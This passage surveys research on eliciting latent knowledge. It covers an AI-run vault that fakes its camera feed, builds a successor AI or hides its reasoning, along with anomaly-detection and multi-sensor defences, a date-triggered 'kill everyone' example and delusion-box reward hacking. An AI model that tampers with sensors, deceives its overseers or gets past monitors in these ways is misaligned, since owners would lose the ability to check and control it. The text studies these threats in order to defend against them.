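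The predictor faces a more serious limit here than with the simulated feed, where it could have followed the diamond but had no reason to. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this limit to any agent that builds a more capable one. The builder has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do, and can reason only in general terms, such as "whatever it does, the footage will look normal". A reader of that page objected that one could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations by hand. That is true, so the limit is one of time. If the plan includes the successor's full program, a predictor with unlimited time could run it and see what happens to the diamond. ELK requires only a reporter that uses about as much computation as the predictor, so in practice the reporter could not discover the theft this way.

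The successor also needs a wide range of possible actions. *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for very simple, closed domains where the best move is already known. A successor that could only lock or unlock one door would be easy to follow, however clever it was.

Shimi thinks it plausible that an honest reporter would also answer "No" if asked whether the plan tampers with the sensors, though this is less obvious than in the earlier case. A lazy predictor doesn't need to track anything after the successor exists, including whether the feed is live. It forecasts the footage by reusing its model of an undisturbed room, so it may have no variable for tampering. The owner could again reveal the problem with a different question, "Does the plan build an AI that could tamper with the sensors?" The predictor must have some information about the successor to forecast normal footage, so an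 honest reporter could answer this one.

### A list of questions with no known end

So far the owner has needed three questions:

| Question | Plan that gets past it |
|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | Replace the sensor feed with a simulation |
| Does the plan tamper with the sensors? | Build a successor AI that might replace the feed |
| Does the plan build an AI that could tamper with the sensors? | Left open |

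Shimi leaves the next plan as an exercise for the reader. One candidate is to pay an outside firm to "improve security", when the predictor has learned only that this firm's clients always end up with normal-looking footage. The firm might or might not build a successor AI, and a lazy predictor could predict the footage without working out which. The owner would then have to ask whether the plan involves anybody whose work could lead to tampering.

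That question would also rule out hiring a locksmith. More indirect questions catch more bad plans, but they also flag more good ones, because almost any ambitious plan involves someone or something that could interfere with a camera.

Lazy predictors matter because they are efficient and forecast perfectly, which makes them hard to rule out when the goal is a worst-case guarantee. Shimi does not argue that they are at all probable, and experiments would have to show whether trained models behave this way. Shimi also does not claim that the problem is unsolvable, since in each example some question seems to expose the plan. In the discussion below the essay, Shimi accepts that the examples would not really apply if the reporter could read the planner as well as the predictor.

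Two examples suggest a pattern, but they don't show that the list of questions is long, and nobody has shown that it ends. Three well-chosen questions might be enough for an owner who wants good odds against ordinary thieves, but a worst-case guarantee needs an argument that the list is complete.

### Would a correct translator notice?

After 1 a.m., the lazy predictor's diamond variable describes an object in a simulation. A good translator of human languages would notice if a word changed its meaning halfway through a conversation. Perhaps an honest reporter should also notice that the variable's meaning has changed, in which case the "Yes" in the table is a mistranslation.

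To decide this, we need an account of what the variable means. Abram Demski, in *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), proposes that a belief means an event to the extent that it tracks whether the event happens. He starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge, which says that you know something if it is true, you believe it, you would not believe it if it were false, and you would believe it if it were true.

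While the cameras are live, the lazy predictor's diamond variable passes this test reasonably well, because a theft would change the footage and therefore the variable. Once the feed is simulated, a theft no longer affects the variable, so the variable no longer means "the diamond is in the vault" in Demski's sense. Even in the plan without a thief, the predictor's true belief doesn't count as knowledge.

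Demski changes the definition in one way that matters for forecasts. Suppose a predictor sees someone push the first domino in a row and knows that nothing will get in the way. It surely knows that the last domino will fall. But if we imagine reaching in to hold up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so under a strict reading of "would not believe it if it were false", it doesn't know. Demski therefore looks at correlation, meaning how often the last domino falls when the predictor expects it to, across all the cases that might arise.

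In a hypothetical set of 1,000 plans, the diamond stays put in front of live cameras in 900, a thief takes it on camera in 80, and the cameras switch to a simulated feed in 20, with a theft in half of those. The diamond variable is set to "on the pedestal" for the 900 and the 20, and the real diamond is in the vault for 910 of those 920 plans. A translator that reads only this variable is therefore right about 99% of the time when it answers "Yes" to whether the diamond is in the vault. A translator that also reads the predictor's information about the feed can separate the 900 plans in which "Yes" is always right from the 20 in which it is right half the time. For those 20, it should answer that it can't tell.

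The 99% would also be a poor guide to what happens in use, because the planner doesn't pick plans at random. If simulated feeds are the easiest way to get perfect footage, the planner may return almost nothing else, and "Yes" will then be right half the time. Demski warns against assuming that a correlation in the training data will hold once the system is in use.

I think this is a good reply to the simulated feed as Shimi presents it, because the direct translator may use everything the predictor has inferred, and there is no reason for it to read the diamond variable in isolation.

 

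The answer "can't tell" is enough to protect the owner, who can insist on a clear "Yes" before running any plan. It also fits ARC's definition of success, because the predictor contains the information that the cameras are cut off, which is enough to show that "can't tell" is a better answer than "Yes".

The reply is weaker for the successor AI, where the predictor has only the information that a more capable AI exists and that the footage will look normal. To estimate how likely the diamond is to be safe, the translator needs its own assumptions about what such successors tend to do. Demski sketches a translator that includes such assumptions. It is a probability model of both the predictor's entire computation and the events people ask about, and it answers each question with the probability of the event given the computation.

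Demski sees two difficulties with this. The model must already know how human words apply in worlds whose basic physics may be quite different from what people suppose, which is much of the problem it was meant to solve. It also needs the right amount of reasoning power. With unlimited reasoning, it would work through the plan and report a theft that the predictor doesn't know about. With too little, it would miss things the predictor does know. ELK requires a level in between, which Demski doesn't know how to specify.

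The lazy predictor has also made no mistake according to what Demski calls computationalism, the philosophical view that what is real is what is computed. For a computationalist, learning that we live in a simulation would not change what our words refer to, and the useful questions would be whether we can get out of the simulation or influence it. But a computationalist who owned the vault would have the same complaint as any other owner, because the owner is outside the simulated feed and is asking about the diamond that a thief can carry away.

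### Tampering first and forgetting afterwards

A translator can use the predictor's information about the feed only while that information exists. A system might corrupt its sensors and then forget doing so. Anyone who inspected its beliefs afterwards would find that it sincerely thought everything was in order.

This could happen in the SmartVault without any intent to deceive. Christiano and colleagues describe a vault that picks all its actions at once, but note that a realistic one would act, observe and plan again. Suppose it makes a new plan every hour. At 1 a.m. it switches to the simulated feed and deletes the record of the switch. At 2 a.m. the predictor starts afresh from the observations so far, which look ordinary. An honest reporter now says that nobody has tampered with the sensors, because the predictor has no evidence that anyone did.

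The owner should therefore ask before the plan runs. At 1 a.m. the predictor has the whole plan, including the switch and the deletion, and must account for the switch to forecast the footage. Periodic checks during the night may catch other faults, but they cannot replace asking beforehand.

Asking early doesn't help if the part of the system that answers has already lost the information. An inner process could devise a plan to fool the sensors and pass it to an outer process in a form that looks harmless. The outer process would honestly approve the plan, and so would the owner. Designers could inspect the inner process too, but one can always imagine another hidden place where the real thinking happened. In the worst case, designers must either build the system so that its thinking happens where they can see it or search the finished system for thinking that may have happened elsewhere.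 A more hopeful approach is to set aside the worst case and look for training methods that make hidden thinking unlikely.

### One question about causes

Christiano's team favours asking about causal history, which might end the list of questions. With a simulated feed, the footage looks normal because a machine computed what an undisturbed room would look like. That is the wrong reason whether or not a thief came, so the owner doesn't need to ask separately about tampering.

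The lazy predictor also contains the ordinary explanation, because it forecasts the simulated feed with its model of an undisturbed room, in which a diamond stays put and a working camera films it. A translator that uses only this model will give the answer the owner hopes to hear. It will also answer yes if the owner asks, "Would the footage look different if the diamond were gone?", because the footage would change in the reused model, even though it wouldn't in the real vault. A broader question therefore helps only if the translator also accounts for the predictor's switch from the real room to the simulated one. With such a translator, one question about causes may well replace the first two questions on the list.

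The successor AI is a harder test because the predictor can't predict what it will do. The predictor may still be able to identify why the footage will look normal. Deep Blue's programmers could explain its victories without knowing its moves in advance, because they knew how it chose them. Suppose the plan could build either a guard, which picks actions that keep the diamond safe, or a forger, which picks actions that keep the footage looking normal. If the predictor can determine which one the plan builds, it doesn't need to predict individual actions to explain the footage. It can trace the guard's footage to a diamond that stayed in place and the forger's to actions chosen to make the footage look normal.

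But the predictor may not have determined whether the successor is a guard or a forger. It might have learned from 200 earlier successors that the footage always looks normal afterwards, a pattern that both guards and forgers would produce. The truthful answer is then that a more capable AI will somehow make the footage look normal. This is not the ordinary explanation, so the owner rejects the plan and keeps the diamond. Christiano and colleagues also want ELK to distinguish people who are safe, for reasons nobody understands, from people who are dead and only appear safe on camera. A predictor that never determined which kind of successor it faced cannot make that distinction.

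The causal question thus stops the regress by making the owner reject every plan whose outcome depends on a successor of unknown aims. This rule is sensible for a vault, but where AI systems routinely design other AI systems, it would also deprive the owner of help from every trustworthy successor. Christiano and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a trained model designs a new kind of AI as part of its own reasoning, and mostly leave the problem to future people and the AI systems that help them. An owner who has to decide now would have to refuse such a plan.

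Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later proposed a check that doesn't need the conversation. The check would find the explanation inside the predictor for why it normally forecasts a diamond on camera, then test whether the same explanation holds for a new plan. This would avoid having to put a reused variable into words. But the check would still have to count the switch at 1 a.m. as part of the explanation, because from then on the lazy predictor forecasts the diamond with the same variable and rules as on any other night.

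## The case for testing how the footage was caused

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model's output arises for the same internal reasons as it did on trusted data. In the SmartVault, the designers would find out why the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond when nobody is tampering, then test whether the same explanation holds for each new plan. Christiano developed the idea with Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, and described it for the Alignment Research Center in November 2022. If it worked, the owner would not need a reporter or a complete list of questions.

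In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu compared the method to quality control in a factory. The factory measures its products and throws out any that are unusually heavy or wide, without having to define every possible defect. Xu wants to measure the reasoning behind the forecast in this way, because good tampering produces ordinary footage that would pass such a check.

### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

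The designers start with clean cases, in which the diamond appears safe and is. In the predictor's forecasts for these cases, millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, cameras at different angles show it in the same place, and it looks the same from one frame to the next. Random pixels would essentially never produce this pattern, so it needs an explanation.

Christiano wants an explanation, which he calls π, of how the network produces the forecast. This differs from saying that the designers trained the predictor to match reality, and reality contained a diamond. After training, the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine what it does with any input, so it should be possible to explain the pattern from the weights and inputs alone. A very simple predictor might have an entry for the diamond and a rule that objects stay where they are. In one that simulates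 physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes between frames. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to prove that a complex network must behave this way, and would settle for a weaker kind of argument.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The footage doesn't change, but π no longer explains it, because the atoms in front of the camera are different. The picture stayed the same because the thief studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. Even a perfect atom-for-atom copy would fail the test. The arrangement of atoms normally lasts because small disturbances can't break it up, but here someone engineered an enormous disturbance to leave no trace.

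The designers also have to know that their clean cases are free of tampering. Xu suggests starting with an untrained system that acts at random and comparing later systems with it. A system like that couldn't coordinate an attack on every sensor. He admits that he doesn't fully understand how this step would work.

### A rule for rejecting plans

A real network probably has many reasons for forecasting a diamond. Some may involve tampering even if the clean cases contain none, because the predictor may still give tampering a small probability. The designers don't know which reasons involve tampering, but if they choose the cases carefully, they may be confident that those reasons account for at most a small fraction ε of the forecasts.

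In the simplest version, the reasons don't overlap and have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ. A set of reasons *S* is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the effect:

sum of *p*ₖ over *S* ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)

For a new plan, the designers work out how much of the predicted appearance of safety each plausibly good set explains, and they keep the lowest figure. If even one plausibly good set leaves the appearance unexplained, they treat the plan as unsafe and reject it.

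Suppose there are four reasons and ε is 0.001, so a set has to explain at least 0.999 of the effect.

| Why the predictor forecasts a diamond | Share of clean forecasts | Lowest fraction explained for a plan that relies only on this reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.70 | 1 | Accept |
| The locks keep a thief out | 0.25 | 1 | Accept |
| An alarm scares a thief away | 0.0499 | 1 | Accept |
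| Somebody fakes the footage | 0.0001 | 0 | Reject |

Only two sets are plausibly good: the first three reasons, which add up to 0.9999, and all four. Leaving out the alarm would lower the total to 0.9501, so both sets include it, and a plan that relies on the alarm passes. The first set leaves out the fourth reason, faked footage, so a plan that relies on faking fails. The designers only needed to know that a reason as rare as the fourth could be tampering, not that it was.

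The rule works here only because ε is larger than the share of tampering and smaller than the share of every good reason. If ε were 0.00005, the first three reasons would no longer be enough, every plausibly good set would include the fakery, and the plan to fake the footage would pass. If ε were 0.05, the first two reasons would be enough, and the designers would reject a plan that relied on the alarm.

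There may be no such value. Christiano imagines a predictor with a billion equally important reasons for expecting objects to stay put, and an ε of one in a billion. The rule could then omit any one reason, so it would reject a harmless plan that depended on a single reason. He thinks designers could handle this by using a smaller ε or asking for plans that draw on the usual mixture of reasons. He is more concerned that the reasons be real parts of the explanation, like terms in a sum. If the designers could sort individual cases into "good" and "bad" however they liked, they could single out any plan, which would make the result meaningless.

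### The simulated feed and the successor AI

One of Xu's examples suggests how this test could catch the lazy predictor, which might seem to pass because it reuses its model of the real diamond for the simulated one. In the example, an AI checks the date every day, behaves well if it is before day 50, and otherwise kills everyone. Its training ends on day 40. Any explanation of why it behaved well has to include the fact that the date check always came out true. On day 50 the check comes out false, so the explanation fails, even though the program hasn't changed.

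For the lazy predictor, the corresponding fact is that the cameras are live. This was true in every clean case, so an explanation of the clean forecasts can treat it as fixed. If the feed is simulated and a thief takes the diamond, that explanation implies that the cameras should show an empty pedestal. The predictor forecasts a diamond instead, so the designers reject the plan. If the feed is simulated but no thief comes, the explanation still correctly predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, and the result depends on whether the test also checks the intermediate steps. Xu leans towards flagging any step that was constant in training and has now changed. Either result would be tolerable, since the diamond is safe.

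The successor AI should fail the test too. If no clean case involved a more capable AI, the explanation doesn't need a step from "such an AI exists" to "the footage will look normal", so a forecast that relies on this step doesn't rest on the normal reasons. The owner doesn't have to think of asking about successors, but the test would reject trustworthy successors as well as those that forge footage. Christiano doesn't offer a way around this. In a 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a critique by former ARC researcher Matolcsi, he writes that an AI that builds another AI will itself be uncertain whether the new one is aligned, and that ARC's approach gives no guarantee about this.

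Christiano also expects the test to catch a predictor that forecasts honestly but suspects it is in a simulation. Such a predictor might forecast well in ordinary conditions, then expect its simulators to introduce errors at a crucial moment. The suspicion would not have affected those earlier forecasts, so the suspicion isn't part of the normal explanation.

Ramana Kumar, another alignment researcher, raised a harder problem in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post. The predictor may use a concept of a lasting object that matches ours in all the clean cases but not in some strange new one. The explanation π could then hold for a case in which the diamond is gone. Christiano replied that this does no harm as long as some other plausibly good explanation covers the clean cases but not the new one, because the rule uses whichever explains least. He asked for a concrete example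 in which every plausibly good explanation of the clean cases also covers the new one, and said he couldn't find one.

Kumar also suspected that the approach was unfalsifiable, since it seemed to define "the predictor knows about the theft" as "the normal explanation doesn't apply". Christiano answered that people could look for a network that plans elaborate tampering while every explanation of its normal behaviour still applies. This is a fair answer, though nobody can do this search properly without a definition of "explanation". The method also needs an efficient way to tell two mechanisms apart, and Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks whether one always exists.

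### When the honest defence is unusual too

Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the clean cases. Then a robber turns up, and the AI stops him with a new kind of defence. The diamond is on camera because the defence worked, which was not the reason in the clean cases. Christiano calls this a more severe problem than the false alarms among ordinary plans, because the test may treat a creative defence with as much suspicion as a hacked camera.

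Most reasons for using a powerful AI involve doing something new. A commenter called Vaniver gave the example of a cancer drug, which can't cure patients "for the normal reason" if nothing has cured them before. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but may be healthy for any reason. Xu similarly wants an AI to be free to deflect a meteor by some method nobody has thought of, provided people then look alive on camera because they are alive.

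If false alarms are rare, people can deal with them. Xu's procedure approves every mechanism that appears in the clean data and flags everything else. Someone inspects each flagged case and adds it to the approved list if it is harmless. With a million clean examples, only about one in a million new cases of the same kind should raise a false alarm. The procedure fails if the world changes quickly, or if the AI has to do things that no inspector can understand. People at ARC disagreed about how soon it would fail. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, also from 2025, Matolcsi recalls expecting alarms whenever a robber brought a slightly different type of drill, while colleagues expected them only for something much stranger. He doubts the disagreement meant much, because nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

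### Two sensors and their common cause

The test can separate "safe for any reason" from "on camera for the normal reason" only if it finds the point in the causal chain where the diamond is safe. A single camera can't locate that point, because every earlier link in the chain also leads to the picture. Christiano therefore adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond, and looks for the latest common cause of the two readings.

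Suppose that in the training data the diamond is there half the time, and each sensor reports it half the time. If the readings were unrelated, both sensors would report a diamond in 25% of cases. They do so in 50%, because the same diamond sets off both. Now suppose that when the diamond is absent, each sensor gives a false reading one time in a thousand, independently of the other. Both then falsely report a diamond in about one in two million cases. An explanation of why the sensors agree has to include the diamond, but it can leave out that coincidence and still account for well over 99.9% of the agreement.

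The test for a new plan goes like this:

1. Explain why the camera and the plate so often agree on the clean data.
2. Consider every part of this explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of that agreement. Keep those that also account for the camera's reading and the plate's reading on the new plan, each taken separately.
3. Among these, find the one that accounts for the least of the agreement between the two readings on the new plan. If the agreement is left unexplained, reject the plan.

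Xu illustrates the test with a predictor whose input is the positions of five levers. Pulling the first three levers builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes one sensor report a diamond, and the fifth does the same to the other sensor. Each lever costs a dollar to pull, so a search for the cheapest way to get good readings will select tampering, which costs two dollars, over the wall, which costs three.

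| Plan | Cost | Why the camera reports a diamond | Why the plate reports a diamond | Must the explanation account for both together? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull levers 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | The wall keeps the diamond safe | The wall keeps the diamond safe | Yes | Accept |
| Pull levers 4 and 5 | $2 | Lever 4 | Lever 5 | No | Reject |

The wall is new, but step 2 requires the explanation to include it, because without the wall the explanation couldn't account for either sensor's reading. The clean data already require the explanation to include the link from a safe diamond to the agreement between the sensors. The agreement follows from these two parts. For the tampering plan, the explanation has to include each lever's effect on its own sensor, but nothing in the clean data requires it to include the two levers' combined effect.

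It is strange to leave out the deduction that both sensors report a diamond, since it follows directly from the camera reporting one and the plate reporting one. Xu hopes for a kind of explanation that doesn't force this deduction. Filan pressed him on a related case, in which a very capable AI wants the diamond to appear safe, so its intention predicts both readings at once. Xu replied that the explanation must describe exactly how the AI affects each sensor, but he called the area confusing.

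The simulated feed makes the same difficulty worse, since one switch can supply both readings. Christiano's sketch allows for a single cause like this. It keeps the links from "robber tampers" to the camera and the plate, and drops only tampering's contribution to the covariance of the two readings, a measure of how far they vary together. He thought this looked plausible for the simple explanations ARC was working with, but ARC mostly set the question aside until it understood explanations better. So the basic test seems able to catch a simulated feed but may also reject a clever defence. The two-sensor version should accept the defence, but it might let the feed through if dropping tampering's contribution doesn't work.

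A fake diamond with the right look and weight is also a problem, because the camera and plate readings would again have a common cause, the object on the pedestal. Christiano notes that the real world offers many more relationships than his two-sensor example. For instance, asking why the object looks the same now as it did an hour ago would expose the swap.

If the owner adds a sixth camera to the five in the clean data, Xu expects the AI to ignore the new camera when choosing actions until the designers collect clean cases that include it. The designers could use the first five cameras to check those cases, provided they didn't replace all the cameras at once.

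### Half of a cover-up

ARC later had another idea for telling a new defence from tampering. According to Matolcsi, who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025, it relies on sensor tampering being fragile. If an AI carries out only half of an honest defence, the diamond may be lost, but the sensors will all show that it is lost. Sensor readings may contradict each other if the AI carries out only half of a cover-up. The designers would therefore delete different sets of actions from a plan, use the predictor to find what the cameras would show each time, and reject the plan if the predicted footage was ever incoherent.

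Suppose a vault has two cameras, and a thief will try both its door and its window. In the last plan below, he also intends to play old footage through any camera the AI leaves unprotected.

| Full plan | Actions kept | Camera A | Camera B | Do the cameras agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar the door and the window | Both | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |
| Bar the door and the window | Door only | Empty pedestal | Empty pedestal | Yes |
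| Play old footage on both cameras | Both | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |
| Play old footage on both cameras | Camera A only | Diamond | Empty pedestal | No |
| Bar the door and the window, protect both cameras | Protect camera A only | Empty pedestal | Diamond | No |

The test judges the first two plans correctly. The third plan honestly protects the diamond, but the test rejects it because removing some of the protection lets the thief tamper with the cameras. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. The weakness matters in practice because a competent thief would want to hide the theft, so a good guard would defend the cameras as well as the door.

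Matolcsi has three other doubts. First, nobody knows how to carry out the proposal. If the plan were in English, one could delete half the sentences and see how the forecast changed, but the ELK setting assumes that people can't read the plan. Random deletions, or noise added to the network's internal activity, might still reveal something. Matolcsi would like to see more such experiments, but he doesn't see how they relate to ARC's research on explanations.

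Second, a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion possible selections, and each additional action doubles that number. He isn't very worried about this, since an efficient search could probably find the informative ones.

Third, the AI could get somebody else to do the tampering. If it plans to hire a crew to tamper with every camera, it either hires them or doesn't, and the cameras agree with each other either way. The same is true of a simulated feed that a single command turns on, and of a successor AI that takes over all the sensors. These plans caused the most trouble for an owner relying on honest answers.

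One reply is to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation for the footage would include "the crew tampers with camera A" and "the crew tampers with camera B", and removing one of these would give an incoherent picture. But the explanation of an honest defence also includes facts such as the strength of gravity, and Matolcsi does not know whether the picture would stay coherent without them. He says he may have misunderstood the proposal and that a better version may exist.

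Matolcsi is also pessimistic about an easier problem that ARC often studied as a first step. Designers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't, and they must detect when the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give, without running the slow model. The definition of an anomaly is clear in this problem. But in one example, the trusted model plays chess by searching every line of play to the end, and the fast one is a neural network. Matolcsi can't imagine matching parts of the network to parts of that search, so he doesn't see how anyone would detect when the network starts to lose on purpose.

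The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommended the critique in its notice *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, named false positives in anomaly detection as one of the objections that concerned him most.

### ARC's work on explanations since then

All of these tests need a definition of "explanation". *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu, tried to base one on how mathematicians make educated guesses. Mathematicians treat two quantities as unrelated until they have a reason to think otherwise, then revise their estimate. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument, or a heuristic explanation when it accounts for something a network does. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be overturned by a further argument.

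The approach assumes that surprising patterns have reasons. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) gives the example of the decimal digits of π. If 11% of them were 3s instead of the expected 10%, we would feel there must be an explanation, even if nobody could prove it. The post proposes a formal version of this belief so that people can ask whether it is true.

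The Alignment Research Center's newer aim is to outdo random sampling. The center bases this aim on what it calls the matching sampling principle, the idea that reasoning from a network's weights can do at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of any given type.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed that this is possible for one simple type of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Their method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. The description consists of cumulants, which include the averages, the covariances, and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The two-sensor test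 depends on one of these cumulants, the covariance between the camera and the pressure plate.

For networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1/1,000 the mean squared error of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four layers, they had 1/10 to 1/100 the error, and with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as running 5,695 random inputs, it estimated probabilities as low as one in 570,000 to within 30%, while sampling did worse than a guess of zero. This is encouraging because tampering may be so rare that designers never see it in a sample.

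But these networks had random weights, and their inputs came from a known bell curve. The vault's predictor would be trained and would work with real footage. Wu and colleagues call trained networks a key challenge, and think explaining one will probably require a record of how training shaped it.

Christiano's 2026 replies to Matolcsi describe how ARC's idea of an explanation has changed. ARC used to think it might have to accept some facts about a network's reasoning without explaining them, such as the value of a queen in chess. That was worrying because one could also accept "the model tells the truth" without finding out why it does. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept without explanation only facts about the outside world that come from data. This makes the goal clearer but much harder to reach. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says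 that good explanations very likely exist for everything a network computes, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. If ARC is going to fail, he expects a significant chance that it will know within 6 to 12 months.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives researcher Mike Winer's own view, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda that is "mostly on the back burner". Winer writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he couldn't begin to explain how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC's main plan is now to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train it until the estimate is low. That plan still needs a way to score outcomes, and Winer notes that anomaly detection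 could help provide one that hacking the cameras wouldn't satisfy.

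## The case for more sensors and independent experiments

An owner can install more sensors without waiting for a theory of explanations. A thief who puts a photograph in front of one camera must also deal with the camera across the room, the pressure plate under the diamond and the guard who checks the room, because a disagreement between any two of them would reveal the tampering. If a trick has a one in ten chance of getting past each sensor, and the sensors fail independently, it has a one in a million chance of getting past six of them.

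Sensors can also supply facts that no truthful report contains. *The Agent Knew* (2026) proves this for AI agents. Suppose an agent has the same task, tools and random seed in two situations, which differ in one fact that decides whether an action is allowed. Until the agent observes something that contains this fact, its inputs and internal activations are the same in both situations. A monitor that reads those activations can do no better than chance, so somebody has to fetch the fact before the agent acts. Monitoring can work well when the agent has the fact. With the model Gemma-4 as both agent and monitor, the monitor ranked a violation above a harmless case 96% of the time, but with gpt-oss in both roles the figure was 78%, against 76% for a placebo.

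The same limit applies to a predictor that has never worked out whether a successor AI is a guard or a forger, but a person who opens the vault may find out which it is.

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the sensors fail independently. Ordinary faults strike sensors more or less at random, but a planner searches for any plan that passes every check. If all six sensors send their readings through one cable, the planner may find a plan that tampers with the cable, and the figure no longer applies.

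### Sensors held back from the predictor

David Dalrymple (known as Davidad), Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell proposed ways of using extra evidence to solve ELK. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later awarded prizes for some of these ideas, and its *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists $5,000 for Dalrymple, $3,000 for Kumar and $2,000 for Maxwell. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* restates the ideas as four strategies and describes how each could fail. It presents the failures only as possible and does not estimate how likely they are.

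The simplest strategy is to hold out some sensors. The owner installs extra microphones or seismographs, never asks the predictor to forecast them, and shows their readings to the people who label the training data. Those people will then correctly label some tampering that fools the main camera.

ARC's counterexample is a better human simulator, which predicts the readings of all the sensors and answers as a person who had seen them would. It needs little more computation than the original simulator. The AI might notice the new sensors or guess their positions from the owner's past habits. Where it is unsure, it can imagine a likely sensor and predict what a person would conclude from the reading.

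A system that can forecast a burglary can probably also guess where its owner would put a microphone. This failure therefore seems fairly likely for a capable AI, although nobody has measured how likely.

In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center post, a commenter answered that the designers control what data the AI gets. They could train an evaluator on the camera and a new microphone together, using scenes in which only the microphone gives the right answer. When they later search for plans, they would feed the evaluator a fixed recording of an uneventful night in place of the microphone's output. This removes the incentive to fool the microphone, because the evaluator gets the same recording whatever the plan does. The commenter called the idea half-baked, and it doesn't help against a plan that replaces every channel at once with a simulated feed, since such a plan fools the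 microphone even when there is no incentive to target it.

### Sensors that nobody has built

A more ambitious strategy is to choose at random which sensors to install and where, then train a model to predict a sensor's reading from a written description of it. People could then look at predicted readings from thousands of positions, far more than anyone could fit with real sensors. Shah had suggested this to ARC privately, along with a counterexample.

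However, every sensor described in the training data existed. If the model gets a description of a camera on the north wall but has information that the wall is bare, it may treat the description as a data-entry error and predict whatever usually follows such errors. ARC thinks this could well be the most natural behaviour for a predictor that understands the world, which makes the failure plausible. It may also be easy to spot. The commenter expected the model to predict something like static, which would mislead nobody.

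The same commenter proposed fixing the problem with edited training data. The designers film a panorama of the vault with no microphone in it, then install a microphone, film the panorama again and record the sound. They train the model to predict this recording from the first panorama, so a model that predicts silence because it sees no microphone scores badly. To cover tampering, the designers record a robot arm disabling the microphone, then install a new one and record somebody walking past. They splice the recordings together so that the footsteps are audible. The model should learn to predict what a working microphone would have picked up.

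ARC replied that the model might learn to predict whatever process the designers used to make the data. The question "What would an ideal sensor show?" then has the same difficulty as "What is really going on?", because the designers can produce correct answers only in situations they understand. This is a strong reply. Training on doctored data may well produce useful forecasts for an ordinary microphone, but it can't overcome the limits of the designers' understanding.

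ARC has another counterexample, in which no sensor would help. The AI secretly builds many tiny machines that take the objects in the room apart and replace them with fakes. If somebody breaks an egg to test it, the machines play the sound of a cracking shell and assemble a yolk. This failure is possible but remote. In a more realistic version, the AI searches the vault for sensors and tampers with every one it finds. If there had been a camera on the north wall, the AI would have tampered with that too. The correct forecast for this imaginary camera is therefore a picture of a diamond, so training the model to be more accurate wouldn't help.

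### Experiments after the event

The owner could also wait until morning and investigate. An AI assistant might explain how to build an X-ray machine, which might show that the vault is empty.

This fails if the tampering covers the results of the experiment too. ARC takes its example from Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, who imagine a device called the delusion box. It sits between an agent and the rest of its environment. If the environment sends the observation *o*ₑ, the agent receives *o* = *d*(*o*ₑ), where *d* is a program that the agent itself chooses. At first *d* passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents would reprogram it:

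- An agent that seeks reward sets the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step.
- An agent with a goal defined by its observations has the box output the observations that satisfy the goal.
- An agent that tries to predict its next observation has the box output something easy to predict.
- An agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, since it learns little from observations it wrote itself.

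For the reward-seeking agent, they give a threshold for using the delusion box. Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least *P*, and not using it is worth less than 1 − *P*(1 − *r*), so the agent will use the box by the time *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

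Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), points out that the arguments are not complete proofs. They also assume that the delusion box exists and that the agent has explored enough to suspect it does. They describe what an agent would do with complete control of its inputs, but don't show whether any agent could gain that control. Hibbard wanted to remove the agent's motive to delude itself by defining its goals over its model of the environment instead of its observations. The agent then needs an accurate model, as *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges, because mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer would be a worse problem than delusion.

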